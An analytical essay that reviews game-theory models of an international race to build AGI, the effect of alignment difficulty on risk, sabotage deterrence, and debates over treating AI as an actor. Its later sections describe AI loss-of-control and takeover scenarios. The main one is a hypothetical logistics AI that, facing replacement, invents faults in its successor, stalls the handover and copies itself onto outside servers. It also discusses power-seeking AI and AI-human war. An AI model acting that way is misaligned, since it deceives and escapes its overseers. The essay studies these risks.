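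*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that can each develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate and give less attention to risk. The first to build AGI gets A and the second gets B. If only one country accelerates, the other has a chance x, below one half, of finishing first. If either accelerates, both lose c, which covers loss of control, misuse and war.

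Suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3. A country can then expect these payoffs:

| Countries' choices | If c is 1 | If c is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay careful | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| It stays careful alone | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |

With a cost of 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but both would do better if they both stayed careful than if they both accelerated. With a cost of 3, a country that accelerates alone sees its payoff drop from 6 to 4.6, so neither wants to break an agreement to be careful. The threshold is (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 1.6 in this example. A government that thinks the cost of the danger is above this threshold can keep to an agreement out of self-interest, if it trusts the other government to do the same.

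A government that doesn't trust the other accelerates, because 3 is better than 1.4, and in this model it would do so however terrible the danger was. Once either country accelerates, both incur c, even if the careful country finishes first. A government therefore can't reduce the danger by staying careful when its rival won't. This assumption may be reasonable for war, which a race could cause before anyone finished, but it seems wrong for loss of control, because a careful winner would presumably be less likely to lose control of its own system.

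Abraham and colleagues also let the countries earn money from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. Cooperation is then easier if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and a careful pace brings better returns in the meantime. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), finds that cooperation may also become possible once a model includes risks that build up over time, such as misalignment and misuse.

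*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the danger as depending on how careful the winner is. Two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that wins after racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, while one that wins after pausing has none. A state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If either state loses control, both get −C, and C can be much larger than 1.

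Suppose the states are equally capable and the loser gets nothing, so that W is 1. At the lowest level of uncertainty the paper illustrates, a state that races against a pausing rival has about an 82 per cent chance of winning. The paper's formulas then imply that an agreement to pause is stable if both states put C above 1.6. This means each thinks the gap in value between a safe defeat and losing control is more than 1.6 times the gap between victory and a safe defeat. If both put C below 1.6, they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

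A state would pause above 8.9 even if its rival raced. This threshold is much higher because pausing alone lowers the chance of losing control only from 15 per cent, when both race, to about 12 per cent. The rival that keeps racing will probably win.

Other beliefs move both thresholds:

| What the states believe | Agreement to pause is stable if C is above | Pausing alone is best if C is above |
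|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The loser of a safe race still gets 0.3 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| The winner is harder to predict (twice the uncertainty) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Racing has a 5 per cent risk instead of 15 | 2.9 | 5.2 |

States that think loss of control is unlikely must therefore think it would be worse before an agreement to pause is stable. (The second threshold falls in the last row because the model also gives a racing state less extra speed when it drops fewer precautions.)

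An agreement is stable only if both states are worried enough. If, in the starting case, one government puts C at 5 and the other puts it at 1, the less worried government races whatever its rival does, and the more worried one then does better by racing too. The more worried government could make an agreement stable by persuading its rival that the danger is serious, but not by pausing first.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, governments would have a reason to race to build it, but the race would also raise the risks of war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. They therefore see a trust dilemma, in which states that care most about survival would prefer to cooperate but fear that others won't.

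Roussel and colleagues say that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, which would make restraint more likely. They cite opinion polls, open letters and government action since 2023, including an executive order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Most of this evidence concerns researchers, voters and official statements, and it doesn't show that either the American or the Chinese government puts C above 1.6. Roussel and colleagues also say that competition still dominates geopolitics.

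When both states observe the "moratorium" in the model, one of them still wins and gets superintelligence, but without risk. The moratorium is therefore closer to a very careful race than to a decision not to build the technology.

*The IAEA Solution* models a deal in which a state that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a deal can sometimes hold without outside enforcement because each side gains by keeping to it.

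### What players did in simulated races

People in a real crisis may not reason as formal models assume. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that three of them ran between 2020 and 2024. Teams played the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies. They chose policies and research projects, some in secret, and a facilitator decided what happened.

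In almost all the sessions, the facilitator offered any team about to deploy the most advanced AI the option to wait. No team delayed because of safety concerns. The companies often told governments how important safety was while neglecting it themselves. In some sessions, players agreed to pause before anyone had built such a system, and those sessions often went better.

Few sessions produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and at least one major party usually broke the agreement. In quite a few sessions, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Most formal models of AI races leave out the danger of such an attack because their players can only choose how fast or how carefully to develop AI.

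Most sessions included people who worked on AI or were training to do so, so ignorance of the risks is unlikely to explain why nobody waited. The rules may explain it better. Teams had victory conditions and a final turn, so a team that waited might not get another chance. Abraham and colleagues point out that players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma should defect in every round if they know which round is last. Real developers don't know when their race will end, and they would have to live with the results.

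The designers also built some of the findings into the game. Unless governments acted early, companies would race ahead and cause problems that governments had to deal with. They also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected in reality, though they now think this pace was surprisingly accurate.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses of their evidence. The facilitators had helped to design the game, judged the players' actions and later wrote the paper. They completed a standard record for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Players who played China usually took safety more seriously than those who played companies. But the players were mostly American and European, and many were less comfortable in Chinese roles, so this result is better evidence of how they see China than of how China would behave.

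The sessions are useful for finding problems that a formal model might leave out, such as an attack by the side that is behind. They can't show how often these problems would occur in reality, because the researchers had no comparison group and the same few people ran every session.

### What the models take for granted

The models differ in their payoffs and in what it costs to be safe:

| Model | Players | Payoff for a safe win, a rival's safe win and a disaster | What safety costs |
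|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Teams | 1, 1 − e, 0 | One unit of score for each unit of safety |
| Han and colleagues | Companies or countries | The prize, little or nothing, loss of winnings | A fee in each round and a fixed loss of speed |
| Stafford and colleagues | States | 0, −e, −1 | Waiting to learn, at a fixed average rate |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Firms | Higher profits, lower profits, no further profits | Waiting for a threshold that rises at a fixed speed |
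| Abraham and colleagues | Countries | A, B, and c less for both | A lower chance of finishing first |
| Roussel and colleagues | States | 1, 1 − W, −C | A lower chance of finishing first |

The players in these models are all states, firms or teams, and the AI never makes a choice. Even in Intelligence Rising, a roll of the dice usually decided whether the finished system was safe. These models put the state-centred tool view in mathematical form, sometimes with companies in place of states. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that treating a state as a single player ignores domestic competition between politicians. An American president facing an election may care more about the next four years than about the country's long-term interests.

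The models also treat AI as a valuable prize with some chance of going wrong. Armstrong and colleagues assume a probability of disaster that rises as teams cut precautions, and they say their model could apply to other technological races. Its calculations would be the same for teams competing to build a new explosive.

A model may be able to show whether rivalry makes people less careful by assuming only that precautions reduce the danger and take time, whatever the danger is. But a fixed failure rate can be misleading if the AI system has aims of its own. In the 2013 model, a given level of safety offers the same protection however capable the winning team is, but a more capable AI system might get past precautions that had stopped an earlier one. Fudenberg and Koh partly avoid this problem by making the danger depend on how far capabilities are ahead of safety.

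The firms in their model still can't speed up safety research. The other models also take as given how much a player must give up to be safer. Armstrong and colleagues accept that the technology largely determines how much a team gains by taking risks, and suggest steering research towards approaches where risk-taking brings little gain.

Slower safety research can matter as much as the rivalry. If safety research in Fudenberg and Koh's model almost stopped, the rate of disaster at which the firms in the earlier example could start pacing would rise from 0.1 to nearly 1. Even then, there would be no risk as long as neither firm went above the threshold. In each of the basic models, some careful choice is completely safe if everyone makes it, so none covers the case where even the most careful choice leaves some risk.

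## Whether ending the race would end the danger

In the basic race models, competitors who stopped racing could eliminate the risk by taking every precaution, so rivalry can explain all of the danger. To test whether this is true of real AI systems, one can ask how much risk would remain if the same developers had no rivals. Rivalry counts as the cause only to the extent that the risk would disappear without it.

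### Taking the rival away

The answer depends partly on how people lose control. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe three ways it could happen. (They are an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of an AI data company.)

People might hand over one decision after another to AI because anyone who refused would fall behind. Competition causes nearly all of this danger, but many of the competitors are ordinary companies in the same market. Peace between Washington and Beijing would relieve the pressure on their armed forces but would do little for a firm whose competitors had automated their management. Peace might also come too late, since Hendrycks and colleagues expect economies to eventually depend on AI too heavily to switch it off.

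One person might deliberately release a capable AI agent without safeguards. Someone tried this with ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to cause harm, but it was too weak to do any. Ending rivalry between states might delay more dangerous agents, but it wouldn't stop people from releasing them.

AI systems might also take over AI research and improve faster than people could make them safe. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, and an owner who makes 10,000 copies of it. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year. Rivalry could tempt a government to start such a process, but whether people then lost control would also depend on how well anyone knew how to control the systems.

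### What safety effort can buy

Rivalry affects how much effort developers put into safety, but how much safety that effort produces depends on how hard alignment is. The 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues uses one number, *s*, for both the effort and the resulting safety.

A small change to the model separates them. Let *s* stand for effort alone, and let *a* be the probability of avoiding disaster at full effort. The chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster is then 1 − *a* × *s*. This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured *a*.

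The ceiling doesn't change how the teams behave. If the leader is ahead by D and enmity is e, the other team gains by overtaking when *a*(*s* − D) > *a* × *s*(1 − e). The *a* cancels, leaving *s* > D/e, as in the original model. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses an effort of 0.4 however hard alignment is. A team without a rival loses nothing by being careful, so it chooses an effort of 1.

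| Most safety that effort can buy (*a*) | Risk with a race | Risk without a race | Share of the risk that ending the race removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 64% | 10% | 84% |
| 0.6 | 76% | 40% | 47% |
| 0.3 | 88% | 70% | 20% |

An observer would see the same corner-cutting in every row. Someone who blamed the whole danger on the race would be right if *a* was 1 and mostly wrong if it was 0.3. Evidence that companies have shortened their safety tests therefore can't show how much of the danger comes from rivalry, because it bears on *s*, not *a*.

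The race model can't settle this question either, and researchers disagree. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) call the difficulty of alignment an open and "hotly-disputed" issue, partly because nobody can get decisive evidence before sufficiently capable systems exist.

The model also doesn't let either team decide not to build the technology, and including that option would favour the rivalry explanation. Suppose a team values the world without powerful AI at 0.5, halfway between disaster and success. If it had no rival and knew that *a* was 0.3, it wouldn't build the technology, because building it would be worth only 0.3. The risk would fall from 88 per cent to zero. With a rival, the team couldn't be sure that holding back would remove the risk, since the rival might build the technology anyway.

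Ending a race could therefore remove the whole danger even if alignment was very hard, as long as the remaining developer knew it was hard. A developer who wrongly believed that *a* was 0.9 would go ahead even without a race, and face a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

### Time to work on safety

The strongest reply to the calculation is that *a* isn't fixed. Researchers need time to learn how to make AI safe, so ending a race might raise the ceiling as well as the effort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suppose, for simplicity, that racing doubles the speed of AI development. Researchers then have half as long to study each generation of AI and use it for safety work before a more powerful one replaces it, so they would know less about safety at any given level of capability. A race would also draw people and computers away from safety research.

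Suppose that ending the race raises the ceiling *a* from 0.3 to 0.6 and effort from 0.4 to 1. Greater effort alone would cut the risk from 88 to 70 per cent, and a higher ceiling alone would cut it to 76 per cent. These separate reductions add up to 30 percentage points, but both changes together would cut the risk by 48 points, to 40 per cent, because the model multiplies effort by the ceiling. Anyone who held *a* fixed would seriously underestimate the benefits of ending the race.

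Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a lot of safety research is useful only if developers are able to stop. For example, researchers test AI systems for dangerous abilities or hidden aims so that developers can hold back a system they couldn't handle safely. In a race, a developer might get a warning from such tests and still feel unable to act on it.

People who favour racing reply that safety researchers need advanced AI systems. Results from weak systems may not apply to strong ones, and strong systems could do some of the research themselves. If so, slowing down AI would also slow down safety research. This is a good reason not to use all the available time while AI systems are still weak. It doesn't defeat the argument about time, because researchers would still benefit from having longer with each new generation of systems.

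More time would help less if the work of keeping AI safe never ended. Hendrycks and colleagues compare controlling a rapid cycle of AI improvement to steering a large institution, which can drift from its purpose and needs constant correction. On this view, *a* could fall again whenever AI systems changed faster than their safeguards.

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sets out how much time governments and companies could gain for safety work at different levels of political will. It allows about ten years with strong international cooperation, one to three years with action by the US government, and two to nine months if a leading company uses its lead over competitors. These figures are planning assumptions, but they show why someone who thinks alignment is hard might still care a great deal about diplomacy.

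Rivalry may also be the cause that policy can affect most. Governments can't make alignment easy, but they can regulate companies and negotiate with other governments. If ending the race removed only a fifth of the risk and nobody could do anything about the rest, governments would still be right to concentrate on the race. Governments can also fund safety research, and Rendall and colleagues want the United States to improve AI safety both by itself and with other countries. But nobody knows how much the extra money would raise *a*.

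### Building a lead and spending it

Some strategists want their country to build a large enough lead in the race that it can slow down before the end. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued for this in "The Free World Must Prevail", an essay in his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. If the United States was only two months ahead of China, he wrote, it would have "no margin at all for safety". If it was two years ahead, it could "cash in" part of the lead by pausing for six months at a critical moment, or by devoting much of its computing power to alignment. Once it was clearly winning, it could offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs if China accepted rules on safety and the spread of the technology.

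The 2013 model supports part of this. If enmity were 0.5, a leader whose advantage grew from 0.2 to 0.5 could raise its effort from 0.4 to the maximum without tempting its rival to overtake. But if *a* stayed at 0.3, the risk at full effort would still be 70 per cent.

Aschenbrenner's argument therefore requires *a* to rise while the lead lasts, and he expects it to. In *IIIc. Superalignment*, another essay in the Situational Awareness series, he writes that nobody yet knows how to control AI systems much smarter than people, but that this is "a solvable technical problem". He expects researchers to align systems slightly more capable than themselves and then use those systems to solve the rest of the problem.

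He acknowledges that this could fail. AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in less than a year, and the automated researchers might themselves be misaligned. Their human supervisors might see good test results without understanding or fully trusting them. A government would then struggle to know whether it had spent enough of its lead.

A leading developer would also have to decide when to use its time. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* suggests that the developer may do best to accept some risk of losing control at earlier stages, so that it has more time later to make sure it can safely hand over work to AI systems.

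How a country gains its lead also matters. Suppose the United States would build superintelligence in four years and China in five. If the Americans speed up so that they could finish in three, their lead grows to two years, but they still have to finish by the fifth year to stay ahead. They have gained no time overall, though they can spend more of it working with advanced systems. If China responds by speeding up to four years, the Americans have lost a year. Slowing China down would gain them time, and Aschenbrenner supports restrictions on chip exports and much better protection against theft.

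### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that China would wait quietly while the United States built up a decisive lead. They expect governments to stop each other's most dangerous projects, and call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government could begin by spying on a project, then secretly tamper with its training, then openly attack its data centres or power supply with malware, and use missiles only as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues think such attacks are already easy enough to deter an attempt to dominate the world with AI, even without a treaty.

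This argument holds for any value of *a*. A rival's superintelligence would endanger every state if it escaped control, and could let the rival dominate everyone else if it didn't, so a government would have a reason to sabotage the project in either case. The strategy fits loss of control into the state-centred view unusually well, because it treats one state's failure to control its AI as a threat to the security of all the others.

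Hendrycks and colleagues seem to think that *a* is low at present. They write that if people let AI research run itself at full speed, losing control would be "highly likely and the default", even with the best existing safeguards. They also worry that governments in a race might accept a risk of 10 per cent or more. They report that the physicist Arthur Compton set a limit of three in a million on the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Ending the race would bring the risk of building superintelligence within Compton's limit only if *a* was at least 0.999997.

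Sabotage could prevent a disaster by stopping the project, but only for a while. Hendrycks and colleagues say the standoff isn't meant to last for decades. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that chips and algorithms would keep improving, so developers might eventually manage without the huge data centres that make good targets. Researchers would have to raise *a* before then, and the threat of sabotage would help them only by giving them time.

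The threat could also start a war. If developers became good at stopping spies and hackers, states could carry out the threat only with missiles, and a government might bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that a rival was training a superintelligence there. Deterrence might also encourage states to train AI systems to defeat human enemies, which could make those systems more inclined to seek power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't tell whether deterrence would raise or lower the overall risk from misaligned AI.

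A government can sabotage only projects that it recognises as dangerous. In June 2026, OpenAI's own leaders didn't understand what their agents were doing, so a foreign intelligence service might easily have missed it too. Even a government that wanted to reassure its rivals by leaving its projects open to attack might struggle to do so. American AI, for example, is spread across several private companies and has many duplicate parts, as Karl Mueller notes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues.

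### Agreeing not to build

Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual reason for racing, the hope of a decisive military advantage, is also a reason not to race. A system that could defeat a great power's armed forces would be as dangerous to its owner if it escaped. It would also have to improve very quickly, because rivals would catch up with a slower system or attack it before it was ready. Rapid improvement would leave little time to develop new methods of control. In the extended model, *a* would therefore tend to be low when the prize was most tempting.

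They take no position on how likely loss of control is, but one of their examples shows why the likelihood matters. Suppose American officials think they have a 90 per cent chance of keeping control of a superintelligence. They also think there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they don't, and they regard a Chinese superintelligence as no better than an uncontrolled one. They go ahead because they prefer a 10 per cent chance of disaster to a 20 per cent chance.

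If the same officials believed that *a* was 0.3, they would expect a 70 per cent chance of disaster even with full precautions. They would hold back, although China remained free to build. Harder alignment makes a careful project less useful, but it also gives governments a stronger selfish reason not to start one. This deters them only if they know how hard alignment is, and rivals might not believe each other's warnings.

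Katzke and Futerman think that such states could trust each other enough to hold back together, and Roussel and colleagues also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival will hold back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better if p is more than one in nine, so inspectors could miss a good deal of cheating without ruining an agreement. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state would do better by racing even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

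Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum choose less favourable numbers. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. They then lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1, because of the dangers, and the payoff for racing alone to 3, because a lead might not bring domination. A state whose rival holds back now gets 3 whether or not it races. But it still gets 1 instead of 0 by racing if its rival races, so a government with any doubt about its rival would do better to race.

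The case made by Rendall's group depends on changing what the rival does. They argue that a rival has more reason to race if a state is racing, and is more likely to show restraint if that state holds back. They also want inspections to catch cheating, and penalties such as sanctions to make it unprofitable. They take no position on whether a state should race if its rival were certain to do so regardless. They consider that scenario unrealistic, and in October 2026 they still saw no sign that China was bent on racing to superintelligence.

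Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful", arguing that governments worried enough to sign one would also see how much they could gain by breaking it. The nuclear agreements of the 1980s left both superpowers with thousands of weapons, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. But a state that secretly restarted its AI project might gain a decisive lead within months.

Katzke and Futerman reply that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which satellites could easily detect. But a satellite image wouldn't show whether a data centre was training a superintelligence or serving ordinary customers. They acknowledge that an agreement would be harder to check if developers learned to spread training over many sites or use far less computing power. These advances would also weaken the threat of sabotage.

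An agreement not to build superintelligence would prevent the danger of losing control of it for as long as everyone complied, no matter how hard alignment was. The difficulty of alignment would matter again when the parties considered whether it was safe to start building.

### A cartel of states and companies

Vaynman and Volpe doubt that governments could agree to limit AI itself, because military and civilian AI are so alike. They argue in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that inspectors couldn't catch cheating without also seeing military and commercial secrets, a problem they call a "dead zone" for arms control. Katzke and Futerman use an earlier version of the same theory to argue that superintelligence is an exception, because no economy depends on it yet and projects to build it would look different from ordinary AI projects.

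Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Its members might put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on special chips, and require them to make decisions in ways people could follow. Countries that wanted advanced military AI from the members would have to adopt the same standards. Companies might join to keep their customers, just as American chemical companies accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention when exclusion from regulated markets threatened to cost them $600 million a year.

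If the cartel worked, states could more easily tell threatening systems from harmless ones, which is one of the two conditions Jervis thought eased the security dilemma. States might then feel less pressure to cut corners. But Vaynman and Volpe designed the cartel to make weapons recognisable, not to make AI systems pursue the right aims. It would let civilian systems operate as "black boxes", yet the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a commercial company's tests.

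The same cartel could also enforce safety rules for civilian AI. The RAND collection's editors suggest that it might introduce the minimum standards Miles Brundage wants. This could raise every member's safety effort, but how much that effort protected them would still depend on *a*.

Vaynman and Volpe's conditions for a cartel also conflict with the other strategies. A cartel could hold together only if any secret advantage from cheating was small and short-lived, and if the first state to reach AGI couldn't use it to eliminate its adversaries. Aschenbrenner expects the winner to be able to eliminate its adversaries, and Hendrycks and colleagues designed their standoff to stop any state from trying. If Vaynman and Volpe are right about how much the winner would gain, states have less reason to race, and more of any remaining danger would come from the difficulty of alignment.

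## Treating AI as an actor or as a product of state behaviour

In the race models, the AI system makes no choices of its own. Some scholars think this omission matters because an advanced AI system might have its own aims and act on them. Others think security studies would lose more than it gained by treating machines as actors.

An imaginary case helps to compare their views. A defence ministry uses an AI system to order fuel and spare parts and schedule transport for its forces. It does this well for eight years, and then the ministry buys a better one. Without being told to, the old system starts reporting faults in its successor that nobody can reproduce, is slow to hand over its records, and copies itself onto a contractor's servers.

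A strategist who holds the state-centred tool view can explain that the ministry came to depend on the system because its rivals were automating too. The strategist can add that the ministry will probably hide the trouble from those rivals, and that its forces will be weaker until it fixes the problem. But the strategist would say much the same about a supply system with a corrupted database.

### A power above states

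International relations scholars call the state system anarchic, meaning that no authority stands above states. A state with a decisive lead in superintelligence might end this anarchy by establishing its authority over the others. Rendall and colleagues point out that if the superintelligence then escaped that state's control, "it might itself become the hierarch". They call any analysis that ignores this possibility "drastically incomplete", which is why they list loss of control as a third danger alongside defeat and war.

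Their reasons for expecting an AI system to seek power resemble the neorealist argument that states seek security and power whatever else they want, because without them they can't be sure of getting anything else. Many writers on AI argue that a system is more likely to achieve almost any aim if it has resources and keeps running. The system doesn't have to be conscious or hate anyone. Rendall's group quotes Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric scheme. The ministry's system might resist replacement simply because it can't keep the forces supplied once somebody switches it off.

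Rendall and colleagues suggest that people and an AI system could face a security dilemma. People would fear that the system was about to gain power over them, and the system would expect them to shut it down first. Each would have a reason to strike early, even if both preferred to cooperate.

They give this idea only a few sentences, but Robert Jervis's two variables suggest that such a dilemma could be severe. Striking first would give either side a large advantage, because people can switch the system off only while they still control it, and the system can stop them only before they switch it off. Defensive steps would also look like offensive ones. The copy on the contractor's servers could be a backup in case the new system fails or the first step in an escape.

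However, Jervis was writing about states that would be content to leave each other alone. If an AI system wants something that humans can't safely allow, people are right to fear it, and reassurance won't help. The security dilemma therefore describes a system with modest aims better than one that wants to control the world.

Rendall and colleagues don't treat any of this as certain. In a survey they cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also cite a review that concluded it was hard to be extremely confident either that such AI posed a large risk to humanity's existence or that it posed none. The survey and the review both date from 2023, when AI systems were much weaker.

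Treating AI as an actor changes the group's diagnosis more than its advice, which is still mostly for states. The group wants governments to share what they learn about safety, as the United States did during the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder for unauthorised people to use nuclear weapons.

RAND's list of hard national security problems includes both AI as an actor and the race to build it. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI might produce decisive new weapons, shift the balance of power, help non-experts make dangerous weapons, become an actor itself, or cause instability. Under "artificial entities" he described a system that escapes onto the internet, acts there beyond human control and perhaps resists attempts to turn it off.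 Under "instability" he described nations and companies racing for AGI and misjudging one another.

Keeping these two problems apart makes sense because a government could solve either one and still have the other. The ministry could have trouble with its supply system even without rivals, and two countries with perfectly obedient AI could still blunder into a war. In the spoken version of the testimony, Mitre advised the government to prepare separate plans for a loss of control and for a Chinese technological surprise.

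The list is less helpful for deciding when a system becomes an entity. Mitre requires "enough autonomy", but it isn't clear whether the supply system has enough. RAND's researchers differ on how much attention such systems deserve. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise called "Robot Insurgency", in which a simulated committee of the National Security Council recommended a US government response. But in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller sets aside in a footnote the possibility that AI might start wars independently, calling it "unlikely and avoidable" in the near term.

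### Would people and AI systems go to war?

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein takes the idea of AI as an actor much further, using James Fearon's 1995 theory of war.

Goldstein's argument covers AI systems that have goals that conflict with people's, can reason about what others will do, and have roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain. The systems would also have to act together, but Goldstein thinks they could do this without a government, perhaps as guerrillas in a civil war.

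Conflicting aims don't usually lead to war, because war is wasteful. Suppose two sides are dividing resources worth 1, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war, and a war would destroy 20 per cent of the resources. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, to each side. Both would prefer any deal that gave each more than 0.4, so there are many deals both could accept.

People and AI systems may fail to reach a deal because they disagree about who would win a war. If war would destroy a fifth of the resources, no deal can satisfy both sides once their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 125 per cent (1 ÷ 0.8). For example, if people were certain of winning, a deal would be possible only if the AI systems put their own chances at 25 per cent or less. Goldstein thinks the two sides could easily disagree enough to rule out a deal. Tests measure AI abilities poorly,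 nobody has ever fought such a war, and both sides would have reasons to bluff. Many people may also assume that machines will always be docile.

AI systems would also be getting stronger, so people couldn't rely on them to stick to a deal. Suppose there are two periods, each with resources worth 1. A war in the first period would settle who controls the resources in both periods and destroy a fifth of them. People have a 90 per cent chance of winning now, so fighting now is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2, or 1.44, to them.

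If people wait, their chance of winning falls to 10 per cent. The AI systems could then expect 0.72 from a war and would accept nothing less, leaving people at most 0.28. Even if the systems gave up everything in the first period, peace would be worth only 1.28 to people, so people would do better to attack at once. If people's chance fell only to 50 per cent, peace could be worth up to 1.6 to them, and the two sides could avoid a war. Sudden jumps in ability are therefore more dangerous than steady growth, as Goldstein also argues.

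Some deals would themselves shift power. If an AI system agreed to have an off-switch, it would become weaker and less able to hold people to what they had promised in return. The ministry faces this problem if it offers to keep the old system running on some minor job in exchange for the system's cooperation with the handover. Nothing would stop the ministry from deleting the system afterwards, and the system could work this out beforehand.

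Goldstein also thinks a war between people and AI systems would be hard to limit. He relies on Thomas Schelling, who argued that enemies restrain themselves by recognising obvious stopping places, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side fights without limits, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Each side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. AI systems may have no cities or civilians for people to spare in return, so neither side would have much reason to think the other is that likely to hold back.

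Goldstein's remedies include better tests of AI abilities, a cap on how fast those abilities grow, trade between people and AI systems, and a territory for AI systems, possibly in Antarctica. A government that saw AI only as a tool would have no reason to consider the last two. Both could also increase the danger, since property and land would give the systems more power.

A weakness of the argument is that it treats people as a single side, when an AI system might do better by joining one government against another. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor's warning that a superintelligent system could send its code to governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. Treating AI as an actor therefore still requires a theory of states. The model also applies only while AI systems are roughly as powerful as people, and that period could be short if AI abilities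 keep rising quickly.

### The case for keeping states at the centre

Fearon's paper on AGI shows what strategists can gain by leaving such scenarios out. He doubts that anyone can usefully define superintelligence and calls "vastly exceeds human capabilities" a placeholder. He thinks it may be more productive to ask what a superintelligence could not do. It could not break the laws of physics or predict where a general would attack if the general decided by a private coin flip. It also could not predict whether a war would break out in a particular year, because that depends on too many small events that nobody can observe. It might design a brilliant weapon, but many people with conflicting interests would still have to change how they worked before anyone could use it.

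Fearon argues that without limits of this kind, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on AI everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers. In one of his imagined exchanges, an AI gets into an isolated nuclear command system by brainwashing the people who run it, and Fearon answers that he is "not sure what could be done in that case".

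Fearon concludes from the difficulty of defining superintelligence that strategists should look for limits, and he says he has no considered views on artificial entities. Rendall and colleagues are therefore not quite fair when they write that he seems to use this difficulty as a reason to discount the threat. The fear he plays down is that another state will get AGI first and use it to dominate. When he mentions the risk of "escape", he means that malicious people might get access to the technology. He leaves open whether an AI system could be dangerous on its own.

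Some of Fearon's limits would help against an AI system with its own aims. A ministry replacing an AI supply system, for example, could choose the handover date by rolling dice and put nothing in writing, so that the old system had no time to prepare. Fearon's main argument is that nuclear weapons protect a state from a rival with better AI because the rival has cities to lose. This is harder to apply to the supply system, which has no cities to lose. Its data centre may also be in a city, which a nuclear strike on it would hit.

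A theory with few actors is also easier to use and test. Two states form one relationship, but if each state's AI system also counts as an actor, there are six. Scholars must then decide what aim to assign each new actor. Survival is a reasonable guess for states, and scholars can check it against centuries of history. Nobody has comparable evidence about AI systems, so a scholar could explain almost anything a system did by choosing a suitable aim for it.

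Kenneth Waltz, who developed the best-known theory of this sort, accepted that states had never been the only actors, but argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that the major actors define the system. By that rule, the hierarch that Rendall's group describes would count as an actor, but the ministry's supply system would not. The rule is sensible for a theory of great powers, but it counts an AI system as an actor only once the system is as powerful as a major state, when a warning would come too late.

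Defenders of the state-centred view can add that people build, fund and deploy every AI system. Whatever the supply system's goals, officials bought it, let it run for eight years and connected it to a contractor's servers. Preventing a repeat will require changing what officials and companies do. These defenders are right about remedies, but human decisions don't fully explain what happened. Governments have armed rebel groups that later turned against them, and the sponsors' original aims don't explain everything those rebels did.

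Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also emphasise people and organisations in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to transform society, but think the pace will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how capable AI becomes. They reject the "technological determinism" of those who expect superintelligence to overcome such obstacles. In an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, two of them objected to treating AI as "akin to a separate species".

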